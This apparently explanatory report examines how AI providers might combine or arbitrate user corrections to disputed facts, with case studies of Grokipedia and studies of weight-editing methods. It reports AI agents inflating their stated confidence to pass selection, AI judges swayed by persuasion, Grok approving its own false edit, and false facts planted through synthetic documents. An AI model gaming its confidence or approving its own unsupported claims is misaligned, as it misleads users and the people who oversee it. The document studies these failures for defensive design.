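| Delay | Sudden floods of reports | Patient attackers | Errors stay in place longer |
| Required evidence | Repeated claims with no support | Planted or misleading sources | Time to check, and true facts that nobody has published |
| Random audits | Widespread lying | A rare false claim | Reviewers' time |
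| Payment for truthful reports | Carelessness and mild self-interest | People with more to gain from a false answer | Money, and a way to score reports |

Identity checks and caps work best together. If the attacker in the fake-news experiments needed 250 examples and the provider used at most five from each account, the attacker would need 50 accounts. Those are easy to get if accounts are free, but hard to get if each one requires a different verified person. To limit the loss of privacy, the provider could ask for verification only when a user wants to change the answer for everyone.

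Waiting before accepting a correction gives honest users time to object and lets the provider notice when many new accounts send the same one. A delay makes sense for a correction about a film prize, which will not change. For a hospital's new emergency number, the provider needs a faster method, such as checking with the hospital directly.

Requiring evidence makes extra accounts much less useful, because several accounts that cite the same page add only one source. The attacker then has to create sources, which may be harder than creating accounts but is possible, as the work on poisoned stores shows. If an AI model checks the evidence, attackers can target it too.

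Audits are good at revealing widespread problems. If 3% of accepted corrections are false, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if an attacker has planted one false fact among 10,000 corrections, a sample of that size has only a 1% chance of including it. The provider can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from corrections that would affect many people or do serious harm if false.

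Audits can also deter lying if the penalty is large enough. If the provider checks 5% of corrections and always recognizes a false one, the penalty has to be more than 19 times what the liar would gain. Losing a free account is a small penalty if the user can easily open another, so audits also depend on making accounts hard to replace.

Payments can reward honesty when the provider will eventually learn the truth. Under a common method, the Brier score, users state a probability and pay a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. But if claiming certainty would get their correction accepted, and they value that at more than the 0.09 difference, they will still exaggerate.

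*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the system selected the most confident agents. Adding a Brier score, which penalizes the gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome, reduced the increase to 0.070, but about half of the agents that could exaggerate their way past the selection cutoff still did so. In another test, where the agents had tools to calculate their payoffs, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the Brier score. Two schemes that compensated agents for the effect of selection reduced this to 2.1% and 0.8%. A provider that gives more weight to confident users should therefore expect them, or AI agents acting for them, to overstate their confidence.

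If nobody will ever check the answer, the provider can use peer prediction, which scores each person's report by how well it helps predict others' reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that this method can reward honest, informative answers, even from people with different background beliefs, if the pool is large and diverse. Fake accounts could undermine the method because one person can make them all agree.

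A system can reward honest sources by including them in its answer instead of paying them. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes one that scores sources and includes only the reliable ones. With enough material to compare, a source that misreports a substantial share of claims will score worse than an honest one. But the guarantee does not cover a source that lies about a tiny fraction of claims, because the system cannot distinguish those lies from ordinary errors. An attacker who cares about only one fact could therefore lie about it and tell the truth about everything else.

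## Letting the provider decide

The main attraction of letting the provider decide is that someone who looks up a disputed fact can catch a lie even from an otherwise honest source.

In the film dispute, a staff member would look for the organizers' lists of winners instead of counting the eleven reports. If the lists show that the film won only prize A, the staff member rules that way, even if a thousand accounts report that it won both. The same person settles all three claims and can make the answers consistent. Users also know whom to blame for a mistake, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for the result of a vote.

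A judge can also ask questions. If an engineer remembers why a bridge closed in 1994 but has no document to cite, the judge can ask how the engineer knows and then look for a maintenance record from that time.

### Is the provider a dictator?

A company that always has the last word sounds like the dictator in the dictatorship theorem, but the comparison is only partly right.

A dictatorship is a rule with F(R₁, …, Rₙ) = Rⱼ for one fixed user j, whatever the others report. A provider that relies only on evidence E instead uses a function G(E), which does not depend on the reports. If all eleven users said "only B" and the organizers' lists showed only A, the provider would answer "only A". No dictator among the eleven could produce that result, because the dictator would also have said "only B". The provider's rule therefore fails unanimity preservation, one of the theorem's conditions.

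The comparison holds if the provider counts as a twelfth voter, because its view then always wins and the answer is only as good as that view. It also holds when the users' word is the only evidence, because a provider that picks one unsupported report over another is imposing its opinion.

The comparison is misleading about what users can do to change the result. The theorem covers only the step from reports to verdicts, so it applies whether the dictator has checked the facts or guessed. Under arbitration, a user with no voting power can still change the ruling by sending a document.

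The comparison can also make arbitration look safer than it is, because the theorem assumes the dictator's report is coherent. Suppose a judge's evidence gives the film a 70% chance of having won A and, independently, a 70% chance of having won B. The chance that it won both is then 49%. A judge who accepts every claim that is more likely than not will accept "won A", "won B" and "did not win both", which is the same contradiction the majority vote produced.

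### How much proof to ask for

The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it. A high enough standard rules out this kind of contradiction. If k claims cannot all be true, their chances of being false add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/k or more of being false. A judge who accepts only claims with a probability above (k − 1)/k will therefore never accept all k. For the film, the standard has to exceed two-thirds, the same figure as the supermajority threshold.

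With a standard of 68%, the judge accepts "won A" and "won B" at 70% each and leaves "won both" undecided. Anyone can still combine the first two and conclude that the film won both, which is slightly more likely to be false than true.

It is better to apply the standard to whole accounts. Suppose an official list that is right 99% of the time shows the film as the winner of A, and a newspaper that is right 80% of the time reports that it won B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand for each prize, and the two sources' errors are independent, the four accounts have these probabilities:

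| Account | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 79.2% |
| Only A | 19.8% |
| Only B | 0.8% |
| Neither | 0.2% |

The judge starts with the most probable account and adds the next most probable ones until their combined probability reaches the standard. The model then states only what is true in all of them. With a standard of 95%, the judge needs "both" and "only A", so the model says that the film won A and leaves B open. With a standard of 75%, "both" alone is enough, so the model says that the film won both. The model's statements are consistent with each other, and the probability that they are all true is at least the standard.

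The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a false claim does c times as much harm as leaving out a true one, the judge should accept the claim only if its probability is above c/(c + 1). When c is 19, that is 95%. The standard for an accusation of a crime should be at least that high, including when the accused person asks the provider to remove it. The person then doesn't have to prove that nothing happened, because the provider has to find support for the accusation.

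Charlie Savage, a reporter at The New York Times, encountered the opposite policy at Grokipedia, where xAI's model Grok decides whether to accept corrections. Savage (2026) wrote in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that the site had the basic facts of Savage's life right but had added false ones. A reader using the name Virginia Belmont, who had already suggested more than 100 edits to the site, asked Grok to review Savage's blog post and correct the errors. Grok refused because the request was vague and the only source came from the subject of the article.

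Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, calls this reasonable as a general policy but notes that no independent source records that an invented event never happened. Belmont's second request challenged only Grokipedia's claim that a National Review writer had accused Savage on August 4, 2020, of quoting selectively from a plea agreement. Belmont included a Justice Department press release to show that the agreement did not exist until August 19. Grok deleted the claim and this time described the same blog post as reliable. Savage later persuaded Grok to fix or remove most of the other errors.

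The second request was better than the first, but it worked because the invented story happened to include a date that someone could check. A judge could have started by searching for the articles. If a search finds 95% of real articles, finding nothing makes the odds that an article is invented 20 times higher.

### Who should judge

Staff can telephone a museum or read a court file, and the provider can hold them responsible for mistakes. Medical and legal claims may need outside experts. Staff and experts both work slowly, so a provider with many users will be tempted to have an AI model judge the corrections instead, even though models are easy to sway.

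*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on correct and incorrect answers. Adding a plausible explanation to an incorrect answer made the judges 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to reject it. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer with one 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% when the added text didn't support the answer. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones, so a sincere user who explains a mistake may mislead the judge as much as a liar does. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the incorrect answers when an explanation came with them.

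AI judges also change their rulings when someone challenges them. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports a stress test in which persuasion reversed 43% of decisions on which the judges had initially agreed and 75% of those on which they had disagreed, although the second group contained only 17 cases. Another test used three challenges in a row. After an expression of doubt, 10.2% of decisions differed from the original. This rose to 39.0% after an appeal to authority, then fell to 18.6% after a challenge based on evidence. The judges' stated confidence did not predict which decisions would change.

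Even the format of the instructions can change a model's verdict. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B label 299 conversations with verdicts such as "agree" and "neutral", then repeated this with a differently formatted prompt that asked for reasons first. The verdict stayed the same in 92.0% of cases. Other models agreed with Qwen between 77% and 90% of the time. Labelling conversations differs from checking facts, but a provider could similarly run each request twice in different words and send the cases where the rulings differ to a person.

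A judge that never changed its mind would also be useless. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which is about AI in legal decisions, argues that a decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable. Its experiments present the model with competing arguments, because hard legal questions have no established correct answers. Many factual questions do, so a provider can measure both faults directly by counting how often good evidence corrects a wrong ruling and how often empty arguments overturn a right one.

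The provider could sensibly let the AI model decide cases where the cited source plainly settles the claim, and send the rest to staff. It could also show the model the evidence from both sides without the users' arguments, which would give users much less opportunity to persuade the model.

### Reasons, appeals and open disputes

For each ruling, the provider should record the exact claim, the evidence on each side, the standard of proof and the reasons. Otherwise, it has to judge the next user's objection from scratch and may give the opposite answer. A public log also lets outsiders look for inconsistent rulings, though it should leave out private details such as a home address.

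Because AI judges give way so easily, users should not be able to appeal by arguing again with the same model. The provider could require them to present new evidence or point out a specific error in the reasoning, and assign a different judge. It should also tell the users on the other side about the appeal, since they would otherwise not learn that they had lost until the model's answer changed.

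A dispute may stay open for weeks, and people will keep asking the question. In the meantime, the model's answer should depend on the evidence and the possible harm.

| Situation | What the model says for now |
|---|---|
| The current answer has a good source and the challenge has none | The current answer |
| Both versions have credible sources | Both, with the source of each |
| The claim accuses someone of wrongdoing and the provider has found no support | Nothing about the accusation |
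| A wrong answer could cause injury, as with an emergency number | Where to get the answer directly, such as the hospital's website |

### Grok as the judge

Grokipedia is the largest public trial of letting an AI model alone decide on corrections. It opened on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles, some copied from Wikipedia and others written or rewritten by Grok. To suggest a correction, a reader highlights a passage, describes the change and can add sources. Grok accepts or rejects the suggestion, gives its reasons and makes any accepted change itself, so it is often reviewing text it wrote. PolitiFact found that the text Grok added to Wikipedia's material lacked supporting citations or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

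The process was fast at first. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected the site's edits from October 2025 to January 2026, and half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article about that work, reports that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions.

Fast decisions were not always consistent. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Hart's December 2025 report for The Verge, describes two requests about the article on Elon Musk, xAI's founder. One user wanted someone to verify a quotation that linked the fall of Rome to low birth rates, and Grok rejected this as unnecessary. When another user made a similar request in different words, Grok accepted it and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary.

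The same article shows how a single judge can produce an incoherent text. Users made contradictory requests about the name and pronouns of Musk's transgender daughter, and Grok edited the article piece by piece, which left a mixture of both versions. To avoid this, a judge has to check each ruling against everything else the model says on the subject.

Ignoring the number of requests did help in some cases. Hart found repeated requests to understate how many people died in the Holocaust, and Grok had rejected them. A system that followed such requests would have understated the death toll.

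Grok also began sending suggestions to itself. These surged in December 2025 and grew to more than three-quarters of the total, and Grok accepted about two-thirds of them. On January 31, 2026, a day after the release of a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him, although that batch mentioned him several times. As CJR notes, no people were involved in such exchanges, so any error that Grok made in a suggestion and missed in its review would enter the article.

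### Why the two counts differ

In a second count, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggestions and got different figures. Their article, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, appeared on the legal and security site Lawfare.

| | Tow Center | DiResta and Robertson |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 to January 2026 | Launch to summer 2026 |
| Source | The site's live feed of edits | Logs of 34,519 pages with at least one suggestion, mostly found by looking for popular pages |
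| Suggestions from Grok | More than three-quarters | 57.8% |
| Suggestions accepted | 70% of people's, about two-thirds of Grok's | 76.5% of factual updates before the halt in April |

Grok's share differs because the Tow Center's period ended while Grok's suggestions were surging. Grok's automated accounts then stopped in stages between March and mid-April, while people kept making suggestions, so Grok's share is smaller over a longer period. Popular pages probably also attract more suggestions from readers.

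The acceptance rates are harder to reconcile. DiResta and Robertson's figure covers only factual updates, but those were 97% of all suggestions, so leaving out the rest can raise the rate by only two or three points. Most of the gap must come from the two counts covering different pages and months. A mass rewrite on March 14 caused the site's log to show many accepted edits as rejected, which should have lowered the later figure. Neither count measured how many of Grok's decisions were correct.

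### Five months without a ruling

On April 24, 2026, Grokipedia stopped deciding on suggested edits. On its article about ChatGPT, Grok approved 12 edits that day and left every later one "in review". DiResta and Robertson first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested a simple update, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had already suggested it, and all the requests were still pending. The researchers then compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found that none of the text had changed.

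By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting on the pages examined. People were sending only about 216 new ones a week, so roughly 3,000 would have arrived since the halt, and most of the backlog was probably older. One person spending ten minutes on each could have cleared the queue in a little over a year. xAI gave no public explanation. One frequent contributor wrote that a member of its team had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end.

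The log was also unreliable as evidence of past rulings. Each suggestion pointed to a passage in an article. When the March rewrite changed those passages, the site relabelled earlier approvals as rejections, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from the site's first week. Nine now appeared as rejected, although their content still seemed to be in the article. DiResta and Robertson could detect this only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy.

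The halt mattered beyond the site because AI systems cite Grokipedia in their answers. Ahrefs, a marketing firm, had counted about 356,000 such citations, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. During those months, people with false biographies could not get them changed. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. He found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about his journalism career, in addition to the one that confused him with a baseball player.

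Thirteen users made 42.6% of the suggestions Grok received from people, and the most active sent more than 8,000. If suggestions were votes, those users would come close to controlling the outcome. Under arbitration, the volume should not affect any single ruling, but it does affect which articles get attention. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, compared 845 pages that users had tried to edit on both sites. Grokipedia's early contributors concentrated on subjects such as Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin and climate change, so errors on quieter pages may have gone unexamined.

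### How Wikipedia handles a dispute

On Wikipedia, anyone can change most articles immediately and anyone else can reverse the change. The page history shows who made each change and why. When editors disagree, they are supposed to argue on the article's talk page, and if that fails they can ask the wider community to comment. An uninvolved editor then closes the discussion, based more on how well the arguments fit the site's policies than on how many people are on each side.

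Wikipedia therefore also gives some people power over disputes, but it divides that power. Volunteer administrators can block accounts or restrict who may edit a page. An elected Arbitration Committee rules on editors' conduct but leaves article content to them. While a dispute continues, editors can add a warning to the article or attribute each version to its source. Hadad and colleagues contrast this with Grokipedia, where the model settles disagreements as it generates the text, and readers see only the result.

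The open process needs many volunteers, and a persistent editor can wear down a better-informed one. Wikipedia also discourages people from editing articles about themselves, so someone whose article is false has to ask others to correct it. A provider could still copy the most useful part, the visible argument. If the model's answer about the film linked to a page with the evidence and the ruling, a user who disagreed could see what the page had left out.

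### What the law requires

The law limits a provider's freedom to decide disputes about people. Article 16 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have false personal data about them corrected. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. A company normally has one month to act on a request, or three if the case is complex. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person how to complain to a regulator or go to court.

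Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can ask the company to restrict use of that data while it checks. For a model, that would usually mean blocking the disputed information from its output.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2025 that an authority can ask for the evidence it reasonably needs to establish that personal data are wrong. The case, *Deldits*, concerned the gender recorded for a refugee in Hungary's asylum register, and the court held that the authority could not demand proof of surgery. These rights cover only personal data, so the director of the film might be able to use them to challenge a false claim about their own prizes, but a fan could not.

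Enforcement has been slow, as the complaint about Max Schrems's date of birth shows. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data could still be in the model.

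People can also sue for defamation when a false statement damages their reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown negligence or damage. But in September 2025, a German court issued a preliminary order against xAI over a false statement by Grok about the funding of the campaign group Campact.

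Correction requests can matter in defamation cases because they are evidence of what the company knew. The activist Robby Starbuck said that Meta had known for months that its chatbot was falsely linking him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He sued in April 2025, and Meta settled that August. Under US law, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, which is easier if the company has received good evidence and ignored it. This gives providers a reason to act on complaints, but also to delete true statements about people who can afford lawyers.

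### What developers tell their models

Leading developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules set the default response when a user disputes a fact. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, have become firmer on this point. The first draft, in May 2024, included an example in which a user insisted that the Earth was flat. The recommended reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the assistant was not there to persuade anyone. Under versions from 2025, the model should give the same facts however a user phrases an objective question. It may acknowledge why someone holds a different view, but it should not change its position just to agree.

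Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this conflicts with an official body's position. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome. The document also asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people at once.

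These rules suit a conversation with one person who is wrong. They do not cover how to combine corrections from different conversations. A model that follows them will still repeat an error it learned in training, even when corrected, until a user provides convincing evidence. It may then change its answer only for that user.

### The provider's own interests

The most serious objection to letting the provider arbitrate is that it may care about the outcome. *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (McGrady, 2025) describes Grokipedia as a return to an older arrangement in which the owner of a reference work controls its contents. Prospect cites the extreme example of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, whose purpose included showing the superiority of socialist culture. A company can be biased without having an ideology, since it may want to protect its share price or avoid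 a lawsuit.

A New York Times analysis cited by CJR found that Musk had manipulated the answers of xAI's Grok case by case. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI then instructed the model to rely on its own analysis. The correction was welcome, but it also showed that xAI could change how Grok reasons about every disputed topic by editing a few lines of text.

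A vote would not take this power away, because the provider would still choose which claims to put on the list, how to weight users and which accounts to exclude as fake. For the film, any of these choices can change the answer. But if the vote is published, outsiders can recount it instead of having to guess what influenced a private ruling.

Publishing the reasons for each ruling helps with this, as long as the provider cannot quietly alter them later. Grokipedia's log would have misled anyone who had no earlier copy. A provider could let outsiders download the whole log every day and compare versions.

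Another reply is that the provider can send some disputes to outside reviewers. Meta already does this with its Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts. Meta pays for the board through a trust, so the board's independence is limited, but it does not answer to the managers whose decisions it reviews. An AI provider that could not afford outside review of every correction could reserve it for claims about the company itself, its owners, its competitors and its critics. Under that policy, a suggestion about whether the Epstein files mentioned Musk would have gone to outside reviewers instead of Grok.

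## Writing the decision into the model and testing it

Suppose the provider has ruled that the film won only prize A, but the model's parameters still encode wins for both A and B. Although the ruling is consistent, the model may contradict itself after it is edited to match. Its parameters do not store "won B" and "won both" as linked entries in a table, so an edit that corrects one answer can leave the other unchanged.

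### How a weight edit works

The best-known weight edits use locate-and-edit methods, which find the part of the model that recalls a fact and change it there. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, set out the calculation for one of these methods, MEMIT. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and part of each layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a grid of parameters, W. MEMIT treats the grid as a lookup table. The incoming list is the key, which mostly reflects the subject of the question, and the outgoing list is the value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. An edit has five steps:

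1. Choose the layers that matter most for recalling facts. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, these are layers 13 to 17.
2. Run the model on a prompt about the subject, with several different openings, and record the key, k.
3. Search for a value, m, that would make the model give the new answer.
4. Calculate the residual, r = m − Wk, which is the gap between the new value and the current one.
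5. Add a change, Δ, to the grid that closes this gap while disturbing other lookups as little as possible.

For a batch of edits, the keys form the columns of a matrix K and the residuals form the columns of R. The change is then

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here C summarizes the keys of the model's existing knowledge. Researchers estimate it from a sample of text, such as 100,000 Wikipedia records, and multiply it by a number that sets how strongly to protect that knowledge. The formula minimizes the total squared error over the old and new keys.

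The formula also shows why edits go wrong. For a single edit, let s = kᵀC⁻¹k, which measures how far the key stands out from existing ones. The edit closes a fraction s/(1 + s) of the gap, or 90% if s is 9. It also shifts the value for any other key k′ by r times kᵀC⁻¹k′/(1 + s). A question with a similar key therefore gets part of the change even if it shouldn't, and a question with a very different key gets almost none, even if its answer follows from the edited fact.

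AlphaEdit, a later method, protects existing knowledge more strictly. It limits the change to the null space of the protected keys, meaning the directions those keys do not use, so the change does not affect them. In practice the protection is approximate, because researchers estimate the null space from a sample.

The usual edit format replaces one answer with another, but the ruling that the film did not win prize B only removes an answer. If the organizers' list names the real winner, the provider can instead edit the model's answer to the question "Which film won prize B?" It then has to check that the model also stops crediting the first film.

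### Other places to put the decision

The provider has three alternatives to a weight edit.

| Method | Reach | Main side effects | Cost | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | All users, but mainly on questions close to the edited one | Damage to other facts and abilities as edits accumulate | Seconds per fact on a small model | Subtract the stored change |
| Entry in a shared store | All users, when the search finds the entry | Conflicts with what the parameters encode | A search for each question | Delete the entry |
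| Training on documents that state the fact | All users, including on indirect questions | The model may bring up the fact where it is irrelevant | Thousands of documents and a training run | Remove the added parameters, if the provider kept them separate |
| Next full training run | All users of the new model | Old web pages may outnumber the correction | Little per fact, but a long wait | Another training run |

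In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared AlphaEdit, prompting and training on documents as ways to plant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 24 facts, one at a time. For the training, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where the fact was true. One planted fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. After planting this fact, the researchers asked Llama to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

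AlphaEdit did poorly on these indirect tasks. Prompting did well, but the model often gave up the planted fact when another model argued against it. After training on synthetic documents, the model used most of the planted facts in indirect tasks and defended them through four rounds of debate. It was less reliable on facts that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity. To stop the model from mentioning the planted fact in unrelated answers, the researchers had to mix in an equal amount of ordinary web text and tag the synthetic documents.

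This makes document training the most thorough method, but also the most dangerous if the ruling is wrong. A model that learned a false ruling this way might argue with users who try to correct it.

A related method has the model reason through questions about background stories that contain the new facts. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) added facts in five batches and found that the model forgot a modest amount from earlier batches, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not drop.

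Waiting for the next training run avoids a separate repair, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that when training texts disagree, models tend to learn the more frequent claim. If the training data contains one corrected page and a hundred old ones that credit the film with both prizes, the model could still learn the old claim.

For a single ruling, adding an entry to a shared store is usually the best first step, because the provider can do it immediately and remove the entry cleanly. The provider should still include the ruling in later training data, in case a search misses the entry.

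### Facts that should change but do not

Hase and colleagues measured how far an edit spreads in a small artificial world. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. They took the right answers from an ideal statistical reasoner given the same sentences and edit.

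The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question. When the edit should also have changed the answer to a linked question, the model answered correctly only 1% of the time. In one case it accepted the claim that a writer had studied at a different university but did not accept a second sentence saying that the claim was true. The model was too small to have learned basic logic, so larger models may do better.

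*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that such failures occur because editing methods search for the smallest change that produces the desired output, much as an attacker searches for a small change that makes a model fail. The edited model may therefore learn a shortcut to the right words without learning what they mean.

Zhang and colleagues' OneEdit improves on this by using a knowledge graph to generate the facts that a user's change implies, including the reversed version, and writing them into the model along with the change. On questions about American politicians that required one further step of reasoning, Qwen2-7B's accuracy was 40% with MEMIT alone and 76% with OneEdit. On reversed questions, accuracy rose from 67% to 92%. The method depends on the graph containing the relevant links, so it would help with "won both" only if someone had entered the constraint.

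Newer methods have the same limit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a method that plans each edit around a set of related facts that should change and another set that should stay the same. This made edits better at both changing and preserving the right facts, but the paper acknowledges that no finite set can guarantee the right effect on every other fact.

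Recent measurements can also rest on very few cases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that two models reached 33% and 50% accuracy on the logical consequences of edits, but the comparisons covered only nine and eight successful edits, respectively.

### Traces of earlier versions

When users disagree, a provider may edit the same fact several times. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested what remains of the earlier versions in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. When a second edit directly replaced the first, the editing method MEMIT reduced the probability of the outdated answer by 89% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, but by only 32% in GPT-2 XL.

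The results were much worse when the second edit stated the change from the other direction. For example, the first edit might make Jacques the husband of Marie, and the second might make Maurice the wife of Jacques. In GPT-J, neither MEMIT nor an older method, ROME, reduced the probability of the outdated marriage by more than a tenth of a percent on average. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it by 97%.

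Editing two facts can also damage a third that links them. Li and colleagues changed the language of *Hamlet* and then the language Shakespeare wrote in, which should have changed the play's language again. GPT-J's probability that *Hamlet* was a notable work of Shakespeare's fell by 65% with MEMIT and 81% with ROME, although neither edit targeted that fact.

Another of their experiments resembles the film dispute because it used questions with several right answers, such as which awards a person had received. They replaced one right answer with a wrong one and then changed it back. In the harder half of the test, where the replacement had little in common with the right answers, making both edits with MEMIT left 72% of the other right answers less likely than before the first edit. If a provider removed the win for A by mistake and then restored it with a second edit, the model could become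 less likely to mention the film's other awards.

Including several right answers in each edit reduced that figure to 4%, but only 80% of the edits then succeeded, compared with nearly 100% before. All of these tests used models that are now old.

OneEdit subtracts the earlier edit before applying a new one, which helps preserve the model's answers to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues had three simulated users edit the same fact in GPT-J, one after another. With OneEdit, 98% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, compared with 33% with MEMIT alone, but the success rate of the edits fell from 99% to 83%.

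Subtracting an edit undoes it exactly only if nothing else has changed. A later edit, Δ₂, corrects the errors of a model that already contains the first edit, Δ₁. Removing Δ₁ shifts the value for the later edit's key, k₂, by −Δ₁k₂. The shift is small if the two facts have very different keys, but edits about prizes A and B share the film as their subject, so removing one could easily disturb the other.

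### Damage from many edits

Large numbers of edits can ruin a model. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a long series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With either ROME or MEMIT, the model's score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, fell from 80% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its score on a test of conversational question answering fell from 73 to almost zero.

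The usual tests of editing can miss this kind of collapse. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, but the edits passed every test of whether the model gave the new answer, and the results of the usual check on neighboring facts looked normal.

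Editing a model can make it worse at deciding when to rely on a document, even if its MMLU score doesn't change. Anand gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned about unedited facts. One edited model had the same MMLU score as the original, 62.75%, but its error rate on the quarter of decisions where it was most confident rose from 22% to 34%. Random changes of the same size to the parameters did almost no harm.

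Anand also tested the models with a search system that returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question. Accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 47% for that model and 45% for one edited with MEMIT. Real searches would rarely return such a difficult mixture, but the result suggests that weight edits could make a model worse at using a shared store, which is a risk for providers that use both.

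Developers of newer methods report much better results, although independent tests are scarce.

| Method | Reported result |
|---|---|
| *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) | Its method, MOSE, preserved general abilities through a series of single-fact edits |
| *ManiEdit* (2026) | Abilities stayed near their original level after 500 edits that each taught a passage of text |
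| *HiEdit* (2026) | Most scores matched the original model's after 10,000 edits, and performance remained strong at 20,000 |
| *EngramEdit* (2026) | The average score on six tasks stayed above 96% of its original level after 5,000 edits |

In the *ManiEdit* experiments, MOSE's scores on three language tasks fell almost to zero within 500 edits. The two papers used different kinds of edits, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it shows that a method can be stable on one kind of correction and fail on another. *EngramEdit* avoids some of the risk by changing only a separate memory component that stores information about short sequences of words.

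Making several corrections about one subject, as in the film dispute, is harder. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested a method designed for such edits on Llama-3.1-8B. The method's overall score was 67% after 20 edits and 59% after 40.

Later edits can also undo earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues found that after 1,000 more rounds of editing, GPT-J preferred the new answer for 85% of its original edits, down from 99%. Updating C after each round to include the newly added facts kept the figure at 97%. A provider should therefore retest old rulings whenever it adds new ones.

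### Combining edits from several parties

CollabEdit is meant for parties, such as hospitals, that cannot show each other their requests. Each party edits its own copy and sends the server its change, Δᵢ, and a summary of its keys, KᵢKᵢᵀ. The server combines them as

Δ = Σᵢ Δᵢ(C + KᵢKᵢᵀ)(C + Σⱼ KⱼKⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket cancels the last part of the MEMIT formula in each party's edit, leaving RᵢKᵢᵀ. The server adds these products together and applies the last part once, using everyone's keys. In theory, this gives the same change that one editor with all the requests would make.

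In a test with ten parties and 500 edits each, the combined GPT-J model preferred the new answer 99.1% of the time, compared with 99.3% when one editor made all the edits. Simply averaging the ten changes gave 54.7%. The parties send a summary of their keys instead of the keys themselves, because an attacker could reconstruct the requests from the keys. But Sugawara and Okada warn that the summary may reveal the keys if a party makes only a few edits.

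Zheng and colleagues define a conflict as two requests in the same round that give different answers for the same subject and relation. When they added a contradictory request for each of 5,000 edits, the share of original edits for which GPT-J gave exactly the requested answer fell from 92% to 49%. On rephrased questions, it fell from 69% to 28%.

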